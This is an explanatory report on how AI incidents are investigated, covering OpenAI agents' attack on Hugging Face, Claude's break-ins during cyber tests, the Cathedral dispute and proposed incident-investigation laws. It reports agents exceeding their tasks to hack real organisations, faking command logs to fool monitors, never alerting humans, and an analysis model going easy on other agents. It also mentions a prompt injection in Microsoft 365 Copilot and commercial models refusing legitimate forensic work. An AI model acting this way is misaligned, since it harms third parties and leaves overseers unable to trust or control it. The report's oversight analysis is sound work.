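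METR's stake is partly its commitment to a cause. It took no fee, and it wants access to future incidents because it thinks outside scrutiny makes AI safer. People can compromise for a good cause at least as readily as for money, and may find the compromise easier to justify. METR also has few alternatives, since only a handful of companies could invite it to its next investigation.

The investigators published some findings that a group writing mainly to please its host would have left out, which suggests that any softening had limits. They reported that more than 90% of the agents established on the message board before the attack quickly joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task and was unethical, but continued anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases of an agent considering alerting a human, and none did. The investigators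 also contradicted OpenAI's published explanation of the motive.

### Asking one OpenAI model to investigate others

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

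Greenblatt and colleagues found that the model was a credulous investigator, often adopting the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

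It also made plainer mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the faked commands. The later search found the 96 transcripts but missed fakes by the agent that had started the message board.

The investigators caught these errors and expect there are more. They warn that their anecdotes may make the agents look more innocent than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. They found no case of the model lying to them but doubt they would have noticed one. They also ran out of time and read little of what the model produced in three of their twelve main searches.

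Some findings depend on the model more than others. The investigators could count messages largely with simple text searches, and they could read the best-known quotations themselves. The figure of 700 attackers depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol counted as taking part. The weakest findings are claims that something did not happen, such as the claim that agents made no sophisticated attempts to hide from humans, because a credulous reader is most likely to miss such attempts.

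Using a different model would have reduced the risk of one copy covering for another. A competitor's commercial model would have required sending that competitor OpenAI's confidential records, but OpenAI could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face had analysed its side of the attack this way, using GLM-5.2. An open-weight model might have interpreted the transcripts less well, but even a partial second analysis would have shown where the two analyses differed.

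### The company's report was the wider one

In several respects, the company covered more of the story than the outsiders did, though one might expect the opposite given the stakes.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, mainly from 7 July |
| Missed warnings | Several, with dates | Outside the scope |
| How training encouraged the behaviour | Examples, and evidence that it became more common | Outside the scope |
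| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Described, including those of 19 July | Later attacks outside the scope |
| Agents' reasoning | Mostly summarised | Quoted and analysed at length |
| Plans to prevent a repeat | Described at length | Outside the scope |

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct come from OpenAI itself. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. Staff traced a security alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the internal system offline, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

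OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But by its own account, staff had identified the board on 27 June, so the company had the information and failed to get it to the people who needed it. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, which is a mild description of an alert that staff investigated correctly at the time. OpenAI did not have to publish the alert, and nobody outside the company seems to have known about it, but readers still cannot tell whether the list of missed warnings is complete.

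Elsewhere, OpenAI's interpretation is more favourable to the company than its evidence supports. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Yet OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and agents had been leaving messages for two months. OpenAI also found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during the model's training, and several of its researchers told METR and Redwood that these models tended to set up improvised message boards. The outside inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

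The two reports also appear to conflict over tampering. OpenAI writes that it saw attempts to manipulate records of the agents' commands, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside investigators found faked commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and thought a scorer would probably have used similar transcripts. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had altered entries already in the log. The difference matters because monitoring, which depends on accurate logs, is central to OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident. The outside investigators could not address OpenAI's claim because they had not seen it.

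OpenAI makes two further reassuring claims that outsiders cannot test. It reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers use. This result comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after the incident. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be an easy test to pass, since OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and passing it is little evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack.

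CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep an investigator's work confidential in later lawsuits, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

### Hugging Face's interests

After the attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each recommended something they offer. Hugging Face was the victim, but it also hosts open-weight models, and in its notice of 16 July it advised other companies to have one ready. It had used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from hackers. The advice may well be sound, and Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Five days later, OpenAI published a statement encouraging security teams to apply for special access to its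 models.

Hugging Face also had security failures to explain. It admitted that flaws in the way it processed datasets had let the attackers in, and said it had fixed them. Its notice is vaguer about how quickly staff were alerted. The company wrote that serious alerts would now reach staff "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that they had not done so on the weekend of the attack. Its early description of the damage covered internal datasets and credentials, but OpenAI reported in August that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had said that its assessment was unfinished, so the narrower description looks more like an early estimate than concealment.

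As a victim, Hugging Face had some leverage. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and the details of the attack released. Delangue had also supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's statement of 21 July. Hugging Face therefore had reasons both to press OpenAI and to stay on good terms with it.

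Neither interest casts much doubt on the basic facts in Hugging Face's account. Its later forensic analysis counted about 17,600 actions, close to the original figure, and OpenAI's records also confirm the break-in. Hugging Face's logs were the most important check on OpenAI. Hugging Face could document the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, whereas the victims of the Key Largo crash had to recover their evidence from a computer that Tesla had built.

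### The dispute over independence

OpenAI and the investigators both call the work by METR and Redwood an "independent investigation". Many people who discussed the report online objected to the word "independent". They pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the dates, could delete text and could decline to invite METR next time, and argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. Some thought three people were far too few for an incident on this scale. Others worried that OpenAI would get the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one.

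The critics are right to object to the word "independent", since this was a commissioned inquiry. METR comes close to independence only in its funding. OpenAI invited the investigators, decided what they could see, and could cut what they wrote.

There are also strong replies, which concern whether the inquiry was worthwhile. OpenAI extended the work twice, from two days to six, and in the extra time the investigators found weaknesses in evidence that OpenAI itself had supplied. It raised their limits on model use so they could get through the records, and it shared reasoning transcripts that it treats as confidential. No law required it to let anyone in. Without the inquiry, the public would have had no outside estimate of how many agents took part or outside evidence of faked commands.

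A criticism that is harder to answer is that METR should have withdrawn when it learned how much was outside the inquiry's scope. OpenAI had announced the inquiry on 29 July, so a public withdrawal would have embarrassed the company. Threatening to withdraw might have won better terms, but it might also have ended the inquiry before the third visit. Publishing was probably better for readers here, mainly because the investigators stated the terms openly. But if evaluators always accept the terms they are offered, companies have little reason to offer better ones.

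OpenAI's own report drew different complaints. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that it includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. The complaint about the models is fair to the technical report but overlooks the accompanying blog post, which quotes the agents repeatedly. The complaint about employees is more serious, because readers learn that on-call staff let the June run continue but not why. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. The outside investigators described those instructions as clearly restricting agents to the intended weakness, which makes it less likely that a careless prompt caused the attack.

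According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, with help from outside auditors, into how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards were adequate. Groups that campaign on AI policy have an interest in treating the incident as a public matter, but their request covered OpenAI's safeguards, which the company had kept out of METR and Redwood's inquiry.

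## Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers were using Claude, its family of AI models, for espionage. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests, and it soon found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In October 2026, it had to respond to another company's report of a break-in at Anthropic itself. Anthropic's stake was different each time, and by the end it was very large. The company was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

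### Three break-ins, then four

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise much like those in ExploitGym, against a fictional target. The prompt said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

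Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that changed its account of every model.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It took credentials, gained access to a database and carried on after recognising that the company was real | It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
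| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company | It suspected that the internet was real but reasoned its way out of the suspicion | It kept attacking in reruns that made the truth clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped once it realised that the target was real | It kept attacking in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck |

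In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That was considerate towards Irregular, but readers could not tell from this which company had left the connection open.

Anthropic also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all in its own favour. It said that it had found the problem through a "proactive review", that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped. Calling the review proactive is generous, since it began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Members of Congress made this point in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, and added that the earliest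 incident had gone undetected for about three months. The claim about the newest model was based on a single run.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the main conclusion. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said it believed. It still blamed the open connection, but now also blamed two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

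The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, which the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January 2026. SecurityWeek reported the disclosure under the headline *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

### Telling the causes apart

The open connection and the models' conduct were both root causes. A model that stopped as soon as it saw signs of a real target would have done little or no damage through the same connection. Deciding how much each cause mattered requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

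Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the original transcripts after changing the evidence they could see. Stronger signs that the environment was real mostly did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking, which suggests that it did not attack only because it believed it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a prompt that stated which systems were off limits might have prevented its break-ins.

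Anthropic also tested different models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A faulty test environment can't explain that gap, because all the models were tested in the same one. The exact rates are less reliable, because the models described the exercise as a simulation, which was true this time.

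Some of the best evidence came from outside Anthropic. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. That incident therefore can't be blamed on a mistaken connection.

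None of these experiments can show how to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular. That would require the specifications the two companies agreed on, their messages about internet access and a history of the network settings. Irregular said it was also investigating, but Anthropic is its client, so Irregular has a reason not to contradict Anthropic's account in public.

### How biased was the July report?

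The mistake in July favoured Anthropic, because customers and regulators worry less about a badly configured test than about a model that rationalises an attack. Anthropic already had some of the contrary evidence when it made the mistake. The July report quotes Mythos 5 observing that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then describes the model deciding that the date, 2026, proved everything was staged. A reader with no stake might have doubted that this was an honest misunderstanding.

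On the other hand, Anthropic published its account a week after it started investigating, said that its understanding might change, and included the details that later undermined its conclusion. It corrected itself bluntly after about six weeks, much sooner than Microsoft corrected its account of the crash dump. Anthropic also reported that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

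It is hard to say how far outsiders pushed Anthropic into this. By September it had the British report and the questions from Congress, and had agreed to let METR examine the transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling those transcripts, so METR's inquiry improved the record before it had properly begun.

The most reassuring claim in the September assessment, that Anthropic found nothing else as serious, is also the hardest to check. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. But the company had just shown that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor, and METR and Redwood had found that OpenAI's model believed other agents' transcripts too readily. Having people or another company's model read a sample of the transcripts would help show how much the search missed.

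Other people's accounts both overstated and understated the models' role in the break-ins. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, which is worse than what either Anthropic report describes. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic publicly added the two faults in its models to its explanation. Researchers who count causes from such entries would record the company's first explanation instead of the updated one.

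### METR's second inquiry

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The terms look better than those METR accepted at OpenAI. The first period is eight weeks instead of six days, METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. METR has promised to publish the terms governing its access and any redactions.

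Anthropic still commissioned this inquiry, chose the investigators and must consent to any extension, although it says METR can have as long as it needs. METR also has an interest in keeping its other work with Anthropic. Its list of publications includes a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October. It lists no findings on the break-ins between those dates. The inquiry's initial eight weeks would have ended in early November.

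METR has contradicted Anthropic in public before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that a particular risk was very low. This public disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than anything in a contract. The members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full, along with a complete timeline, and complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information they had already requested.

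### The 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI, which it had detected in mid-September (Fortune, 2025). It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, said the group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

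Many security researchers were unimpressed. A security company that exposes a hacking group normally publishes indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that let others search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic published none and named no victims, so outsiders couldn't confirm that China was responsible or that Claude had done as much as Anthropic said.

Some critics suspected that the announcement was advertising, and Daniel Card, a British security specialist, called it "marketing guff". Anthropic's claim that spies relied on Claude implied that Claude was powerful, and the company also argued that defenders needed AI like Claude to keep up. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people into regulating openly available models out of existence. He had a stake too, because he worked at Meta, which was giving such models away at the time.

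The report would be an odd advertisement, though. Anthropic admitted that the hackers had tricked Claude into helping them, and that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. Anthropic also made an error that flattered its product, writing that the attack had involved thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A company intent on deceiving people would probably not have fixed the mistake so quickly.

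Anthropic had reasonable grounds for withholding detail. Victims may not want publicity, police may be investigating, and hackers can learn from a full report how they were detected. The group had also relied mostly on freely available tools, so it may have left few distinctive traces. But without publishing the evidence, Anthropic could still have asked an outside security firm to examine its logs and state publicly which conclusions they supported.

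Later events have made the central claim of Anthropic's 2025 report more believable. In January 2026, four months after Anthropic detected the campaign, an early Opus 4.6 broke into real systems with no hacker guiding it. The objection that AI could not do such things is now much weaker. The criticism of the report's evidence still stands, because a model's abilities don't establish who used it or how much of the work they did themselves.

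### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that lets outsiders test the company's security and report what they find. The agents got into business systems through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Washington Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, and a summary of the Post's story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds more from both sides.

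| | Cathedral | Anthropic | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting records, pay and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models | Limited parts of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, code or model weights | Anyone given Anthropic's and the suppliers' logs |
| Speed | Under 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software | Anyone given both companies' logs |
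| Detection | Cathedral reported the flaws through the programme | Anthropic had already noticed some of the activity, and cut off access the same day | Anyone given Anthropic's alerts and the date of Cathedral's report |
| Seriousness | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral overstated the danger to national security | Nobody conclusively, since this is a judgement |
| Research rules | It kept access to data to a minimum | Cathedral broke some rules and did not disclose everything it did | Anyone given the rules and the agents' records |

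Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack. It had raised $160 million and planned to work on US military cyber operations, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026).

The points on which Anthropic and Cathedral agree are fairly safe to accept, because each had a reason to expose the other's errors. Agents got into Anthropic's business systems through outside suppliers' software. They probably didn't reach the model weights, since Cathedral would have had every reason to say so if they had. Anthropic's statement that nobody else had used the same route is weaker, because Cathedral couldn't know whether anyone had.

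Opposed interests don't help to verify a claim that suits both sides or matters to only one. Cathedral wanted people to believe that its agents had done the work quickly and with little human help, and Anthropic's public reply did not dispute the agents' part in it. How much Cathedral's staff guided the agents is therefore an open question, as it was for the hackers in 2025. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours may also be compatible with the days of failed attempts in Anthropic's account, depending on when Cathedral started counting.

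The people who commented on the seriousness of the break-in had interests too. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, was alarmed by how quickly it happened. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, and the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's products after the company refused to let them be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Alex Stamos, who reviewed the draft at the Post's request, is head of security at Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Anthropic's. He thought the findings were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but added that every company struggles with this problem. His is still the most useful opinion available, because he had read the draft and his conclusions were not what either company wanted.

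The accusation of rule-breaking would be the easiest part to settle. AI agents normally leave a record of each command they run, so a referee with Cathedral's records and Anthropic's logs could compare what the agents did with what the programme allowed and what Cathedral reported.

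## Proposals for independent investigation of AI incidents

No law provides for an independent party to settle a dispute like the one between Cathedral and Anthropic. Existing laws mostly require an AI developer to report an incident to a government office, and leave the developer to work out the cause. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned about recent incidents from AI companies, victims, outside researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

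### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
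- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in immediate danger, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority.

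At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The wording of the law largely explains why. The attack injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and took Hugging Face's data, not OpenAI's model weights. The remaining criterion was deception, but when Snow spoke, METR and Redwood had not yet published their finding that agents had faked records of their own commands. Even with that evidence, the case would have been arguable, because the law requires the deception to materially increase the risk of catastrophe and the fakes seem to have been small experiments. But the law relies on developers to recognise and report incidents, so the state may never see the evidence that would put a case over the threshold.

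An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers also limited the duty to report hacking to cases that caused physical harm.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. This is plausible, because that bill covered models that acted on their own in ways that raised the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Wiener has a stake in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. His campaign had also benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support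 from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, which might give him a reason not to say it.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must outsiders investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident, as above | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
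| European Union, AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | For general-purpose models, the European Commission's AI Office | No |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for New York's deadline. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 would have required reports even for incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, but legislators later amended it.

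OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but the Commission isn't required to do so after an incident. Developers also have no duty to tell one another what they learn from an incident.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Unlike an incident investigation, an audit checks whether a company follows its safety procedures, and it may take place months after something has gone wrong. If each developer hires its own auditor, Illinois will also have the same arrangement that was usual in Gujarat, where auditors passed most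 of the plants that broke the pollution limit.

### The main proposals

METR published a framework for investigating misbehaving AI agents on 28 July 2026. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would ask what the agents did, including whether they deceived people, worked together or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also examine root causes, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

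To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to see how often similar behaviour appears there. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would be far better evidence of a root cause than an engineer's opinion, but retraining a large model is expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a smaller one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

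METR's framework depends on companies agreeing to it. GovAI proposes changes to the law instead:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as actual harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
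6. Try out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and frankly.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The first two would probably have made the Hugging Face attack reportable in California, but not every proposal includes them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty, on the model of nuclear power and aviation, but only after a company had deployed its system. That would leave out attacks by unreleased models such as OpenAI's prototype.

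The fourth recommendation addresses a problem that a reporting duty can't solve by itself. Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack and still guessed wrongly about which kind of model was behind it. Transluce has the same difficulty identifying models in *Incident Investigations*, its series tracking AI agents through the traces they leave on the public internet. One October 2026 entry describes agents apparently searching historical newspapers, and lists the model and its operator as unknown. Transluce needs no company's permission for this work, but it can't see the agents' instructions or reasoning.

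LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, wants a federal investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the institute describe the proposal in a *Guardian* article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only when a clear trigger applied, and would have to limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could have priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

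Before the recent incidents, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and recommended an independent investigator for AI. Their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people inside or outside them, and reports from the public and journalists. Each type of report would fill gaps in the others. In healthcare, for example, CSET found that relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

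None of these investigators could do much without records. Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds that developers should keep and hand over on request:

- logs of what the agent did
- documentation of the system, along with access to it
- information about the tools the agent used

They match these to the possible causes of an incident, which may lie in the system, in its surroundings, or in how the agent understood its task. In one of their examples, security researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot leaked private information. A log showing that the email had reached Copilot would point an investigator to the surroundings. Without the log, the leak might look like a fault in the model's training.

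### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, traces it to a 269-page draft released seven weeks earlier. The bill would require independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. Government-licensed "independent verification organizations" would also continually assess the largest developers, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

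The FRONTIER Act would probably improve scrutiny of developers' safety plans more than incident analysis. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, the same scale as California's definition. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that. The bill would also override state laws on auditing and incident reporting, which would give companies one set of rules but could end Illinois's audits before the first one took place. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

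Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes another bill, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes dangerous actions that its developer did not intend. A shutdown would stop an incident but not explain why it happened. The September and November proposals to replace the Cyber Safety Review Board are closer to what LawAI wants, and the September one would let the new board compel testimony. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

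### Who appoints the investigators, and who pays

A developer that chooses its own investigators can choose lenient ones, so LawAI and CSET propose having a public body investigate instead. But governments can interfere with public bodies. The Trump administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation, and a future administration could interfere to protect an AI company it favoured or harass one it disliked.

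Legislation gives some protection against this. The Cyber Safety Review Board originated in an executive order, while Congress created the NTSB by statute, with five members on fixed terms and no more than three from one party. Even so, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. It may be safer to let several governments investigate, so that no single one can cover up an incident. That conflicts with LawAI's suggestion to give one agency priority, and with the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws. Duplicate investigations would take up developers' time, but if only one body could investigate AI incidents, a developer would gain more by capturing it.

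These proposals should be affordable. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year, and METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. Donations free METR from depending on developers' fees, but donors may have their own causes or hold shares in AI companies. A levy on all large developers, paid into a central fund as in Gujarat, would avoid both problems if the amount didn't depend on what investigators found. Smaller developers could fairly object to paying for their bigger rivals' failures, so the levy should probably rise with revenue.

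### Getting the evidence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. An investigator with subpoena power could have required OpenAI to provide that information.

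Lawsuits can also compel evidence. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group may be able to demand internal records, but it would be looking for evidence that helps it win, and a settlement could keep that evidence private.

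Developers have a serious argument against handing over records. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, customers' data and attack methods that work, and a government archive full of them would attract spies. Outside evaluators are targets too. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's offices, as METR and Redwood did. The law could give them the right to choose what they read there, which METR and Redwood lacked.

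A subpoena also can't recover records that no longer exist. Storing every transcript would be costly and could harm users' privacy, so the rules would need to set a time limit on storage and include stricter requirements for risky uses, such as tests of hacking ability. The logs also have to be kept where agents can't tamper with them, since some of OpenAI's agents learned to fake theirs.

### Controlling the text while encouraging candour

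Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after seeing Anthropic's comments. A veto can still influence a reviewer who knows about it. It also distorts the public record, because readers see only the reviews a company allowed.

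Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, but METR says that they had no editorial control. These terms let investigators keep a conclusion that a company dislikes, although they may have to publish it without the supporting evidence. A public agency could go further by letting the developer propose cuts and deciding on them itself. Developers would worry that officials might misjudge what helps an attacker or a competitor, so the agency could give them a few days to appeal to a judge before it published.

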